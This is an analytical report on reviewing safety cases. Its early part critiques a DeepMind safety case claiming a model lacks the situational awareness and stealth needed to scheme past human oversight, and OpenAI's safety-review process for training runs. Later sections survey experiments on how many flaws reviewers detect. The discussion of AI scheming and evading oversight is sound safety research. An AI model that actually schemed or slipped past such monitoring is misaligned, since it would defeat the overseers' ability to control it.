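| Definition | Is the claim too broad or too narrow? | The main claim covered all severe harm, and the argument covered only scheming |
| Directness | Does the evidence address the claim itself? | The tests recorded behaviour, and the claim was about a missing ability |
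| Relevance | Is the evidence about the right thing? | The tests mainly examined the model alone, and staff would use it with tools, memory and monitors |
| Robustness | Could a small change in the evidence overturn the claim? | The human scores used for comparison were few and noisy |

Two members of the team divided this work. Each checked every element of one branch of the argument for faults in the logic, then criticised the other's findings. Each branch therefore gets a close reading followed by a sceptical one, and this takes less time than two full reviews.

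But the second reader starts from the first reader's list, and so is more likely to miss a fault the first reader missed than if both had started without a list, as the two reviewers did in the study by Greenwell and colleagues. The published review doesn't give the number of findings each person made or withdrew.

Dividing an argument also makes it easier to miss faults in how the parts fit together. In the outline above, the first premise requires "basic" situational awareness and the second denies "sufficient" situational awareness. If the two terms mean different things, the conclusion doesn't follow. A reviewer who reads only one premise has no reason to notice the difference, so someone should check that terms are used consistently across the whole argument.

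To audit the evidence, the reviewer checks whether each cited document exists, whether it supports the claim, and how far to trust it. SCSC suggests looking at how many mistakes the document contains, who reviewed it, and whether the people or software tools that produced it were capable of doing the work.

When Barrett and colleagues audited DeepMind's case, they found neither the threat modelling nor the examples that DeepMind said supported its claim about human oversight. The closest thing in the paper was a short paragraph comparing the model to human employees. DeepMind also cited sources to show an expert consensus that severe harm requires situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues read these sources and found that one of the two main ones also discussed failures that don't require such awareness.

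Even accurate evidence may support a claim only weakly. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that we would be surprised to see it if the claim were false. Suppose that 95% of models without situational awareness would fail DeepMind's tests, but 60% of models with it would too, because the tests also require persistence and skill with tools. If a reviewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model lacks situational awareness, the model's failure raises that probability to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%.

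Barrett and colleagues reasoned along these lines but did not publish numbers, because any they chose would have been highly subjective. They concluded that the tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in actual use. The two members who did this work found that it made them examine the evidence carefully, but its outputs were not directly useful.

It is a mistake to raise every conceivable exception to an argument. A reviewer can always think of one, so only those that might plausibly apply are worth raising. SCSC gives the example of someone who infers that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the car is travelling at 80 miles an hour. The inference fails if the car is on a private road.

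### Recording the objections

Barrett and colleagues recorded their logical objections as defeaters and labelled each with the claim it attacked. Where they could see a solution, they added a recommendation. Their published list contains 20 defeaters and notes that DeepMind had already identified ten of them. Recording which doubts the authors already know about is useful because the reviewer can then ask why they think the claim still holds, rather than repeat the doubt.

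SCSC advises reviewers to be specific, because an author can do more with "lack of coverage" than with "insufficient argument". The following findings are invented, but they concern a real claim in DeepMind's case and draw on the published review. A poor one might read:

> The section on human oversight is unconvincing. The threat modelling is weak and there is not enough evidence. Please strengthen.

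A good one might read:

> The case claims that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." It cites threat modelling and examples in support but contains neither, only a paragraph comparing the model to human employees. The stealth threshold depends on this claim. If ordinary employees can cause severe harm despite oversight, a model might do so with less than top human-level stealth, and the test results would not rule that out. We ask that you either describe the oversight in this deployment, with evidence of how well it works, or lower the threshold and compare the test results with the new one. We think you need to answer this before anyone relies on the case.

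Both reviewers noticed the same problem, but an author who received the poor finding might add two pages about the importance of oversight and think the problem was fixed. The reviewer who wrote it also called the threat modelling weak when there was none to assess. The good finding shows the author which claim is in doubt, what is missing, what else depends on that claim and what would resolve the doubt. Its reviewer doesn't call the model dangerous, because nothing in the finding shows that it is.

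A record of findings should also leave room for the authors' replies. The published review includes no reply from DeepMind, so readers can't tell which objections DeepMind accepts. Barrett and colleagues describe their work as only a first response to a published case, and recommend several rounds of exchange between reviewers and developers.

### Deciding which objections the authors must answer

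A long list of objections can make the important ones hard to find, and Barrett and colleagues did not rank their 20. Reviewers can sort objections by asking whether each one, if right, would change the decision.

By that standard, DeepMind would need to answer the objection about oversight, because the stealth threshold depends on it. It would also need to correct its main claim, which is too broad. Rewriting one sentence would be enough if DeepMind is willing to argue only about scheming. The noisy human scores might be acceptable if the model did far worse than every human, because better measurements would be unlikely to reverse the result.

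Accepting a doubt still requires a reason. DeepMind listed many doubts about its own case and said it expected the case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. Barrett and colleagues say in one place that a completed case should have no defeaters, and in another that some may remain if people have assessed, communicated and accepted the risk. An inductive argument can meet only the second standard.

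Reviewers should also demand more rigour when the stakes are higher. Barrett and colleagues considered how bad the harm could be, how widely people would use the model and how easily anyone could stop it, and judged that the case needed to be rigorous. But they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything. DeepMind cited it in the model card but may have intended it as exploratory research. Barrett and colleagues reviewed it as if a deployment depended on it, and said so. Many of their complaints, such as the lack of a quantified estimate of remaining risk, would matter much less for a research paper. Before starting, a reviewer should ask what decision the case supports.

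Reviewers who accept a case should also set conditions for reopening it. DeepMind expected its argument to cover the model's immediate successors within four months. But situational awareness makes a model more useful, so developers have reason to increase it, and a case that depends on the model lacking it may not stay valid for long.

A safety case may soon support the decision whether to continue training a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for "structured safety documentation" before developers continue any reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the most advanced models. OpenAI says this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but describes that as an aspiration. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases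 and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development or deployment.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese news report, describes the internal review process in OpenAI's guidelines. A second team member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report that includes a separate assessment of the risk. The team responsible for the training run must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

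A mistaken objection could therefore delay an expensive run, and a missed fault could let a dangerous one continue. Reviewers may also have little time. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI restarted this kind of training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. The DeepMind review took three months and completed one round of comments, so a review that thorough would have to start long before anyone needed the result.

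## Experiments on reviewers of safety cases and structured arguments

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures how many planted flaws human reviewers find in a safety case. Greenwell and colleagues planned a similar experiment in 2006. The nearest completed work consists of an experiment on the notation authors use, an experiment in which members of an intelligence-analysis group judged two weak arguments about health care and politics, and a software company's account of reassessing its own product. Applying this work to trained safety reviewers requires generalising from other people or other tasks.

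### The planned trial of the fallacy catalogue

Greenwell and colleagues planned an experiment to measure how much their catalogue improves a reviewer's accuracy. Students and professional engineers would read a set of safety arguments and mark the fallacious ones. One group would use the catalogue and a control group would not.

No results from the planned trials seem to be publicly available. William Greenwell was a doctoral student at the time, so his dissertation is the obvious place to look, but searches found neither the dissertation nor any other report of the trials. The team may have dropped the plan or run the trials without publishing the results. Without results, the plan is not evidence that the catalogue works.

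In a 2005 report on the same project, Greenwell and colleagues described a smaller trial in which they applied the catalogue to the three industrial safety cases they had already studied. But those cases had helped to shape the catalogue, so it was likely to fit them, and its designers applied it themselves.

The planned trial would have been a much better test, though accuracy can stay the same even when a catalogue changes which arguments reviewers mark as fallacious. Suppose reviewers read 20 arguments, ten of them fallacious. Without the catalogue, a typical reviewer marks five of the fallacious arguments and one sound one. With it, the reviewer marks eight of the fallacious arguments and four sound ones. The detection rate rises from 50% to 80% and false alarms quadruple, but the reviewer judges 14 arguments correctly each time, so accuracy stays at 70%. Whether the catalogue helped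 depends on how much worse it is to miss a fallacy than to make an author answer a mistaken objection.

A reviewer can also flag a fallacious argument for the wrong reason and still score a point. Separate arguments are easier to review than a long document in which the reviewer must first find the argument. A good result in the trial would therefore have shown only that the catalogue helps people judge arguments that have already been picked out for them.

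Such a trial needs many reviewers. A standard approximation for the number in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (s/d)²,

where s is the standard deviation of the reviewers' detection rates and d is the improvement the experimenter hopes to detect. With that many, the experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If detection rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the catalogue adds 10 points, each group needs about 64 people. Students are easy to find in such numbers. Practising safety engineers with a day to spare are not, and a result from students might not apply to them.

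### Intelligence analysts and Toulmin's diagrams

Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues (2004), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, tested whether setting out an argument's structure helps people judge it. They worked for MITRE, an American research and development corporation, and were interested in software for intelligence analysts. The experiment is relevant to safety cases because, according to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, the early research behind GSN and CAE largely built on the scheme that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958.

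Toulmin divided an argument into six parts. The example in the table is his own.

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | Harry is a British citizen |
| Grounds | Give the evidence | Harry was born in Bermuda |
| Warrant | Connects the evidence to the claim | People born in Bermuda are generally British citizens |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | The relevant statutes |
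| Qualifier | Shows how strong the claim is | "Presumably" |
| Rebuttal | Gives the exceptions | Unless his parents were foreigners, or he has become an American |

The participants were 22 employees of the corporation who belonged to its intelligence-analysis community. Of the 20 who described their background, ten had worked as intelligence analysts, for periods ranging from less than a year to 26 years.

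Each participant read one article of about three pages. Twelve read an argument that better health care in the United States can also be cheaper, and ten read an argument that the Saudi monarchy would not survive the next ten years. The experimenters had altered both articles so that they looked reasonable but had serious holes, such as not dealing with any objections. The Saudi article was written to fit Toulmin's six parts, and the health care article fitted them less well.

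After reading the article, participants rated how strongly they agreed that it made a sound argument, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). They then worked through a six-page tutorial on Toulmin's scheme, filled in a blank template for the article, and rated it again. Since both articles were weak, Cheikes and colleagues predicted that the second rating would be more critical.

| | Health care | Saudi monarchy |
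|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 | 10 |
| Average change (positive means more critical) | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| t statistic | 1.87 | −0.80 |
| Approximate 95% confidence interval | −0.1 to 1.3 | −0.8 to 0.4 |

The last row is calculated from the published averages and t statistics. Cheikes and colleagues reported the change for the health care article as statistically significant, using a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in only one direction. That choice is defensible because they had predicted the direction. But a two-tailed test gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the confidence interval includes zero.

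They suggested that drawing the structure may help people criticise an argument that is not already well structured. To support this, the effect has to differ between the two articles, which a significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other doesn't establish. The changes differ by 0.8 points, with a standard error of about 0.4, which gives a two-tailed p-value of roughly 0.06. The idea is plausible and would support SCSC's advice to redraw a prose safety case in GSN, but this is weak evidence for it.

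The lack of an effect for the Saudi article is also weak evidence. Cheikes and colleagues published no power calculation, but their figures allow a rough one. The true average change would have had to be about 0.9 points for the health care article and 0.7 for the Saudi one to give an 80% chance of a significant result. Those are large changes on a five-point scale. The experiment could easily have missed an improvement of half a point, which would be well worth an hour's work.

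The study also had no control group that rated an article twice without drawing its structure. The tutorial and the template took participants a little over an hour on average, and people who spent that hour rereading the article might also have become more critical. Participants could probably also guess what the experimenters hoped to find. Cheikes and colleagues acknowledged this second problem but doubted that it explained the result, partly because the Saudi ratings did not become more critical. The Saudi ratings are also some evidence that the time spent does not explain the result, since the Saudi group spent about as long on the template.

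The experiment recorded participants' ratings but not which faults they found. A participant might have given a lower rating after spotting the missing objections, or after deciding that the writing was dull. Even a clear difference in ratings would therefore not have shown that participants had detected the faults.

### Ten readers, ten different diagrams

The templates may be more useful to safety reviewers than the ratings. Ten people set out the structure of the Saudi article, which the experimenters had written to make this easy. One person found a single piece of evidence in it and another found 22, and their versions ranged from 98 to 1,205 words. Two reviewers who set out the structure of the same prose safety case could therefore criticise rather different arguments, although people trained in GSN might agree more than people given a short tutorial on Toulmin.

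Nine of the ten also recorded at least one rebuttal, though the article contained none. The empty box may have prompted them to think of objections, as a reviewer should. Or they may have credited the author with dealing with objections the author had ignored, mistakenly repairing the argument while reconstructing it. The published counts fit either explanation. A template for safety reviewers could avoid this ambiguity with separate boxes for objections the author raises and objections the reviewer adds.

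In the last part of the experiment, 20 participants each received a template someone else had completed for the article they had not read. They rated the argument from the template, then read the article and rated the argument again. For the Saudi article, the two ratings hardly differed. For the health care article, participants rated the argument 1.2 points less sound from the template than from the prose (t = −4.22, p < 0.01), a much clearer effect than the one in the main test.

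Cheikes and colleagues thought the health care templates were hard to understand, and participants who found them harder did show a larger gap between the two ratings. Another possibility is that the templates exposed weaknesses that the prose then obscured. Cheikes and colleagues found this less plausible, because participants read the article straight after the template and had little time to forget any weaknesses they had seen. They may well be right, but the possibility is worrying for anyone who reviews a well-written safety case. A reviewer can guard against it with little effort by writing down doubts about the diagram before reading the text.

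The experiment is weak evidence of how much a trained safety reviewer would gain. They might gain more because they draw better diagrams, or less because they can see the structure without one. Cheikes and colleagues suggested that more training and more detailed templates might change the results, and advised getting evidence before building software based on the idea. When they searched for earlier experiments in 2003, they found only one since 1990, which tested the scheme as a training method and showed no difference from a control group.

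### Hobbs's experiment on notation

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) described an experiment on whether the notation used for a safety argument influences its structure. The abstract does not give the number of participants, their task or the result. Chris Hobbs worked at BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products. He summarized the experiment in a later company paper, *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019), and cited it as "some evidence" that using GSN leads to confirmation bias.

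Without the numbers, readers can't tell from that sentence how strong the evidence is. The strength also depends on what the experiment counted. If authors who used GSN divided their main claim into more branches than authors who used another notation, that would be a difference in structure unrelated to bias. Better evidence would come from giving two randomly chosen groups the same file of favourable and unfavourable test results and counting how many unfavourable results each group mentioned.

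Even then, the cause might be the notation. Hobbs complained that GSN had few ways to express doubt. An extension let authors colour a claim yellow to show that there was evidence against it, but provided no way to work out how this affected the rest of the argument. An author who had serious doubts but no way to express them would draw a one-sided diagram without being biased. The notation would then need to change, because warning authors about confirmation bias would do little good.

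The experiment also examined only the arguments that authors produce. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether reviewers compensate for a one-sided diagram or are misled by it. If GSN does encourage one-sided arguments, the problem could be widespread. Yuan and colleagues cite a figure that 75% of British military aircraft have safety cases with arguments in GSN.

### The dispute over confirmation bias

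Nancy Leveson is associated with the objection that an author asked to show that a system is safe starts with that conclusion. This objection applies whatever notation the author uses. Hobbs takes a similar view and cites the Nimrod inquiry as a warning of how dangerous it can be to assume a system is safe.

Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases at the University of York, think some criticisms of safety cases are easy to reject, such as the one that assumes they are written only at the end of development. But they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. They and the critics therefore agree that people who write safety cases can be biased. They still disagree about whether safety cases make this bias worse than the alternatives would, and whether anything in the process corrects it.

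One reply is that every method of assurance has the same problem. Engineers who must show that a product meets a detailed technical standard also want it to pass. Habli and colleagues say the question should be whether requiring safety cases works better than other approaches, and where and when. This is fair, but the alternatives may not be equally open to bias. If a standard lists 50 tests and requires the result of each, an author has little room to select favourable results. A safety case gives the author more freedom to choose the evidence, but also to address hazards that the standard's writers did not foresee. Nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing the two.

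Another reply is that review corrects the author's bias. Yuan and colleagues describe a review as an exchange in which one party defends the safety case and the other attacks it. Having someone attack the case should help counter the author's bias, but Yuan and colleagues also say that the quality of a review depends largely on the reviewer's expertise, even when software guides the exchange. Even an expert may never learn of a test result that the author left out.

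A third possibility is to make the author look for defeaters, as in eliminative argumentation. Hobbs describes this as a positive use of confirmation bias, because an engineer who sets out to show that the system is unsafe will look for evidence that it is.

This could work, but bias can return when the author decides whether a doubt has been resolved. An author who wants the product certified might list 100 doubts and dismiss 95 of them too easily. The case would look more self-critical than an ordinary one but might be no more reliable. Hobbs concedes that exposing problems may not suit someone trying to push an inadequate product through certification. The method probably helps most where authors want to find problems but have been asking the wrong questions.

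### What QNX found when it changed the question

QNX had prepared assurance cases for its operating system in 2010 and in each year from 2012 to 2016. It wrote each case twice, once in GSN because outside auditors expected it, and once as a Bayesian belief network to convince its own safety engineers. A Bayesian belief network is a diagram that attaches probabilities to statements and combines them into a degree of confidence in the main claim. The auditors accepted the cases and issued certificates under international standards for electronic safety systems and, from 2013, for road vehicles.

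For the 2018 certification of the same product, QNX added eliminative argumentation to its GSN diagrams. Hobbs reports that this uncovered more than 20 problems the earlier work had missed. QNX fixed the trivial ones immediately. Others needed changes to its procedures that would take time. For these, QNX sent the certification body 13 requests, and in each it admitted a failure to meet the road-vehicle standard and set out a plan to correct it.

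One problem concerned static analysis, in which a software tool looks for likely errors in code without running it. Programmers had to publish the tool's results whenever they submitted a change for review. In earlier years, people preparing the case had asked programmers whether they followed this rule. The programmers said yes, and a check of some randomly chosen reviews supported this. In 2018 they instead asked the programmers, "can you think of any occasion when the process was not followed". Some could, because the new results did not always appear when a reviewer sent a change back and the programmer resubmitted it, sometimes several times.

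The programmers had worried about this for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report. The random check could have missed it by chance. If one review in 20 broke the rule, a sample of 20 would contain no violations about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The check might also have looked only at the first submission, when the results were always there.

Another doubt concerned a document that warned customers about bugs affecting safety. Staff would have said, if asked, that the company sent it out regularly. But when the team tried to show that the document might arrive late, they found that QNX had not always kept to the schedule, and managers began tracking delivery every quarter. The team also questioned the tests in which QNX deliberately introduced errors into the core of the operating system. They could not rule out that these errors differed from the random ones that occur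 in use, so QNX began making the tests more realistic.

Only the last of these is mainly a fault in reasoning, since test results from unrealistic errors may not support a claim about real ones. In the other two, people had accepted a claim about the company's procedures that was not quite true. A reviewer who knew all 33 fallacies could have read the 2016 case closely and found nothing wrong with the inference drawn from "programmers always publish the results", because the evidence against that statement was what the programmers remembered.

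This is a company's own before-and-after account, without a control group, written by an employee who favoured the new method. Hobbs doesn't say how many problems each earlier assessment had uncovered, so the figure of 20 can't be compared with earlier results. Some of the problems may have arisen after 2016. A team trying a new method may also work harder than one preparing its seventh case with the old method. Hobbs notes that an ordinary audit could have found all three published examples.

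The account is still more informative than a general claim that a method is useful, because it describes particular problems that QNX acted on and that reflect badly on work it had previously presented for certification. The explanation of the static analysis problem is also convincing, because the same programmers apparently gave different answers to different questions. But Hobbs doesn't say how many doubts the team raised, only that it was able to eliminate most of them, and nobody independent appears to have checked whether the team was right to eliminate them.

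We cannot conclude that the auditors' detection rate was low, because nobody knows how many faults the earlier cases contained, how many the auditors reported, or whether the missed ones were visible in what the auditors saw. The account is mainly about authors inside a company who could question their colleagues. An outside reviewer could ask the same questions, but only with access to the staff, and programmers might be less willing to admit lapses to an auditor.

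### What practitioners report, and what remains to be tested

Other practitioners also look for reasons to doubt their own cases, as QNX does. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 12 of the 19 practitioners described challenging a case with arguments against it. They generally found this valuable but had difficulty applying it. Some practitioners used checklists, many based on recognised standards such as UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles and others written by their own companies.

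These are self-reports, which show what methods people use but not how many faults they miss, since a reviewer who has overlooked a fault has no reason to report it. Habli and colleagues make a similar complaint about the main earlier investigation of assurance cases, which relied on published literature and interviews. Still, if working reviewers already use a checklist, the control group in a trial of the fallacy catalogue should have one too, because the practical question is whether the catalogue adds anything to it.

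Habli and colleagues give several reasons for the scarcity of experimental work. Few safety cases are public, companies cannot share their data, and the research is labour-intensive and has little funding. A company is also unlikely to pay for the same assurance work twice so that researchers can compare two methods. They add that results may depend on the type of system and the setting, so a method that works for an aircraft manufacturer may fail in a hospital.

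They therefore want researchers to explain how a safety case is supposed to improve safety, and then to test rival explanations against each other. For example, a safety case might work mainly by making engineers think about their system. If so, software that wrote the argument for them could remove the benefit even if it produced a better document.

Some of these explanations would be easy to test. QNX's experience suggests that engineers disclose more when asked for exceptions to a rule than when asked whether they follow it. A company could put each question to a random half of its programmers, then check the lapses they report against its records. This would take a few days and would not require a second safety case.

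## Planted-error experiments in journal review and software inspection

Medical journals ask outside experts to review papers before publication, and software companies ask engineers to inspect a specification before anyone writes the program. Researchers in both fields have given many reviewers the same document with known faults, which let them calculate a detection rate. Nobody seems to have done this with human reviewers of a safety case. The journal researchers usually planted the faults themselves, while the researchers in the software experiments below first searched the documents and listed the faults that were already there.

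### Nine major flaws in a medical paper

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) describe a large experiment at the BMJ, a British medical journal, in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. They took three published reports of clinical trials, disguised their origins, and inserted nine major and five minor flaws into each. The 609 reviewers who agreed to take part knew the papers belonged to a study. The researchers randomly assigned them to a one-day workshop on reviewing, a self-study package based on the same material, or no training. Everyone was due to review the first paper before the training, the second two or three months after it, and the third about six months after that.

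On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major flaws, or 29%. This figure comes from *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishers, gives the standard deviation as 1.9, so finding only one major flaw, or as many as four, was not unusual.

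| Average number of major flaws found, out of nine | No training | Workshop | Self-study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 (24%) | 2.96 (33%) | 3.14 (35%) |
| Third paper | 2.71 (30%) | 3.18 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |

Schroter and colleagues concluded that short training has only a slight effect. The trained reviewers also wrote better reviews, but the improvement was smaller than the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor. A safety regulator might be more impressed by the table, which shows that the self-study group found almost 50% more major flaws in the second paper than the untrained group did, though its reviewers still missed about six of the nine.

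By the third paper the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Both trained groups were still ahead, so the training may not have worn off completely. The gap narrowed partly because the untrained reviewers did better, perhaps through practice or because the third paper's flaws were easier to see.

The papers were very poor, and most reviewers still reached the right verdict. For the second paper, 76% of the untrained reviewers, 84% of the workshop group and 92% of the self-study group recommended rejection. A journal can reject a paper for three serious flaws without finding the other six. In a safety review, however, the authors are likely to correct the three flaws and resubmit the case, and the reviewer may then take the corrections as a sign that the case is sound.

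Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper, in which case the detection rates understate what they could have found. Others searched the literature and discovered that the papers were altered versions of published ones. Some of these reviewers assumed the papers must be good, and some looked harder for errors.

Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, where researchers had not assigned people to treatments purely by chance. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper found this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Schroter and colleagues warned editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context. Missing context is also hard to spot in a safety argument.

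In 1998, Baxt and colleagues tested journal reviewers with a fictitious manuscript, and Godlee and colleagues varied the conditions of review by hiding the authors' names from some reviewers and requiring some to sign their reports. The 221 reviewers who replied to Godlee's team commented on an average of two weaknesses, and the groups did not differ significantly. One group did not know it was in a study, which gives some reason to think that reviewers perform about the same whether or not they know they are being tested.

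### Later evidence on training

Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, found ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Longer contact with an expert has not clearly worked better. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017) planted ten flaws in each of five papers and gave half of their 78 trainee neurologists a mentor to discuss their reviews with. On the last paper, the mentored trainees' reviews scored 3.25 out of 5 for quality and the others' 3.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 44 trainees reviewed that paper, so the trial could have missed a useful benefit.

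The mentored trainees agreed more strongly than the other group that taking part had improved their understanding of research methods. Yet both groups scored lower on a test of statistics and research methods at the end than at the start. At the BMJ, 81% of those who attended the workshop expected their reviews to improve. Surveying safety reviewers about whether a catalogue of fallacies helped them would therefore be a poor way to find out whether it did.

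### Errors that nobody planted

A planted flaw may be easier to notice than a natural one because it clashes with the text around it, or harder because someone chose it to be difficult. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, used a real paper about a stem cell treatment for heart failure that contained many pairs of contradictory statements. For example, it reported a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which would be 36.2 people.

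The researchers asked 260 readers, half of them medical students, to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies. The readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of the readers found none. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a negative score on a scale of heart failure. But the readers found two discrepancies that the researchers had missed, which brought the total from 37 to 39. A list of known faults can be incomplete even when its compilers have studied the document at length.

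A detection rate of 5% is far below the 29% at the BMJ, but the studies differed in so many other ways that we can infer little from this about natural versus planted errors. Cole's readers typically spent 20 minutes on the paper. The BMJ reviewers took just under two hours on average, according to figures in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Cole's readers also had to notice bad arithmetic, while the BMJ reviewers had to notice bad research methods. Only 30% of Cole's readers later described looking for discrepancies in both of the paper's first two tables, although they had agreed to do roughly that.

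A closer match is a finding, cited in *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, that journal reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. These deficiencies had not been planted and the reviews were ordinary, yet the reviewers did somewhat worse than those at the BMJ. This comparison therefore gives no sign that planting flaws makes reviewers look worse than they are.

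At the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where editors rate each review they receive, reviewers who found more of the planted flaws in a test manuscript also tended to get higher ratings for their normal reviews. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports a correlation of 0.53, so differences in one measure account for about 28% of the variation in the other. The test evidently measures something editors value, but it would be a poor way to choose between two particular reviewers.

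### Software inspectors with three kinds of guidance

Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, investigated what reviewers should have in front of them while they read. They ran the experiment first with 48 graduate students in computer science and then with 18 professional developers from the telecommunications company Lucent Technologies. Participants worked in teams of three, and each team inspected two specifications, one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator (24 pages, 42 known faults) and one for a car's cruise control (31 pages, 26 known faults).

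Each member read the specification alone for up to two hours and wrote down any faults. The team then held a meeting of up to two hours to agree on a single list. The teams used one of three methods:

- **Ad hoc.** Reviewers received a list of fault types, such as missing functions and ambiguous information, and no other help.
- **Checklist.** Reviewers also received detailed questions about each fault type, drawn from checklists used in industry. A typical checklist question is "Are all interfaces clearly defined?"
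- **Scenarios.** Each member of the team received a different step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault. One looked for inconsistent data types, one for incorrect functions, and one for missing or ambiguous functions.

The table gives the average share of the known faults that the teams reported.

| Teams | Document | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
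| Students | Cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals | Water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals | Cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Teams using scenarios did best in every row. Across both documents, student teams using scenarios found 51% of the faults and professional teams found 38%, compared with 35% and 21% for the other two methods combined.

In their summary, Porter and Votta describe the checklist as no more effective than the ad hoc method. The difference between the two was well within chance for the students, but the checklist was significantly worse for the professionals. The professionals' result rests on four inspections with each method, which is too few to conclude that checklists do harm, but neither group showed any sign of a benefit.

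The professionals found fewer faults than the students with every method. One possible reason is that the students were taking a course in formal methods, and most of each specification was in a formal notation. The statistical tests had almost the same outcomes for both groups, so Porter and Votta argued that researchers shouldn't dismiss experiments on students, which cost much less. Their argument is encouraging for anyone who wants to test a fallacy catalogue but can't recruit dozens of safety engineers.

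Gohar and colleagues worried that predefined categories would make people less creative in thinking of other kinds of doubt. Porter and Votta's results are somewhat reassuring. They estimated afterwards that their scenarios covered fewer than half of the faults in the documents, but one student team found 74% of the faults in the water level specification, so it must have noticed many that the scenarios didn't cover.

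Porter and Votta don't report false alarm rates, and reviewers who follow a procedure might raise more false alarms as well as find more faults. The scenarios also both divided the work and told each reviewer how to do it, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit a team would get by dividing an ordinary checklist among its members.

### Faults lost in meetings

The teams found few new faults in their meetings. Professionals first found 5.0% of the known faults at the meeting, but they left off their final list another 6.7% that a member had found while reading. The figures for students were 3.9% and 7.2%. The net loss was 1.7% for professionals and 3.3% for students, and neither figure differs significantly from zero.

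Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have persuaded a reviewer that a genuine fault wasn't one, or that reviewers may have forgotten a fault or been unable to reconstruct it. Reviewers in their experiment met a day or two after reading, but in industry the gap is often a week or two, so more faults may be lost. A team can prevent most of this by attaching every member's original list to the team's report and giving a reason for each item left out. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recovered several points from their first notes in much the same way.

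Meetings may still be useful for removing false alarms, which Porter and Votta's figures for gains and losses leave out. The people who wrote the specifications were also absent, so nobody could settle a doubt by asking them.

### A fallacy catalogue used as a checklist

A safety reviewer with the list of 33 fallacies is much like Porter and Votta's ad hoc reviewers, who also had a list of fault types. Adding questions about each type, as Yuan and Kelly do for their argument patterns, turns the list into something like Porter and Votta's checklist. If the software results carry over, the questions won't help reviewers find more fallacies. The experiment provides no evidence on whether a list of types is better than no list, because every reviewer had one.

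Journal reviewers also have checklists of what a trial report should contain. Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to check the items probably make little or no difference to how complete the papers are, based on two studies with 421 manuscripts. The completeness of papers is a less direct test of reviewers than counting the faults they find, since an author may not fix an omission that a reviewer points out.

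The more promising idea is to turn parts of the catalogue into scenarios and give each reviewer a different one. A scenario for fallacious composition might look like this invented example:

1. List every claim that rests on claims about separate parts of the system.
2. For each pair of parts, write down what passes between them.
3. Find where the safety case deals with each of these exchanges.
4. Report any exchange that it doesn't deal with.

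In the EUROCONTROL study of European airspace, the parts are geographic areas, and aircraft pass between them. A reviewer at step 3 would look for a claim about handovers and find none, without having to suspect an omission beforehand. A second reviewer could check that each important term keeps the same meaning throughout the document.

Such a procedure is harder to write for detecting arguments from ignorance. A reviewer can list every claim that relies on a lack of contrary evidence, but must then judge whether the search for that evidence was good enough, which can't be reduced to a list of steps. Scenarios may work best for inconsistencies and gaps, the faults Porter and Votta designed theirs to find. Somebody on the team should probably also read the whole case without a scenario, since three procedures won't cover everything.

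### Whether the results apply to safety cases

The argument for applying these results to safety review is that safety reviewers also read technical documents to find what is wrong with them. The reviewers in the BMJ trial, like safety reviewers, were judging whether evidence supported a conclusion. The BMJ reviewers, the readers of the stem cell paper and the professional developers differed in training, time and materials, but the average reviewer or team in each group missed most of the known faults. Anyone who believes that safety reviewers find nearly all faults needs to explain why they would do so much better than these groups.

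Length is one of several candidates. Two hours for a 24-page specification is five minutes a page. At that speed, the 500-page air traffic control case that Yu and colleagues mention would take about 42 hours, not counting the supporting documents. Related statements are also further apart in a long document, which should make contradictions harder to notice.

Safety reviewers may have much more time, however, as the DeepMind reviewers did. Extra time seems to help, but perhaps not much. In Cole and colleagues' experiment, readers who spent longer tended to find more discrepancies, but the correlation was only 0.22.

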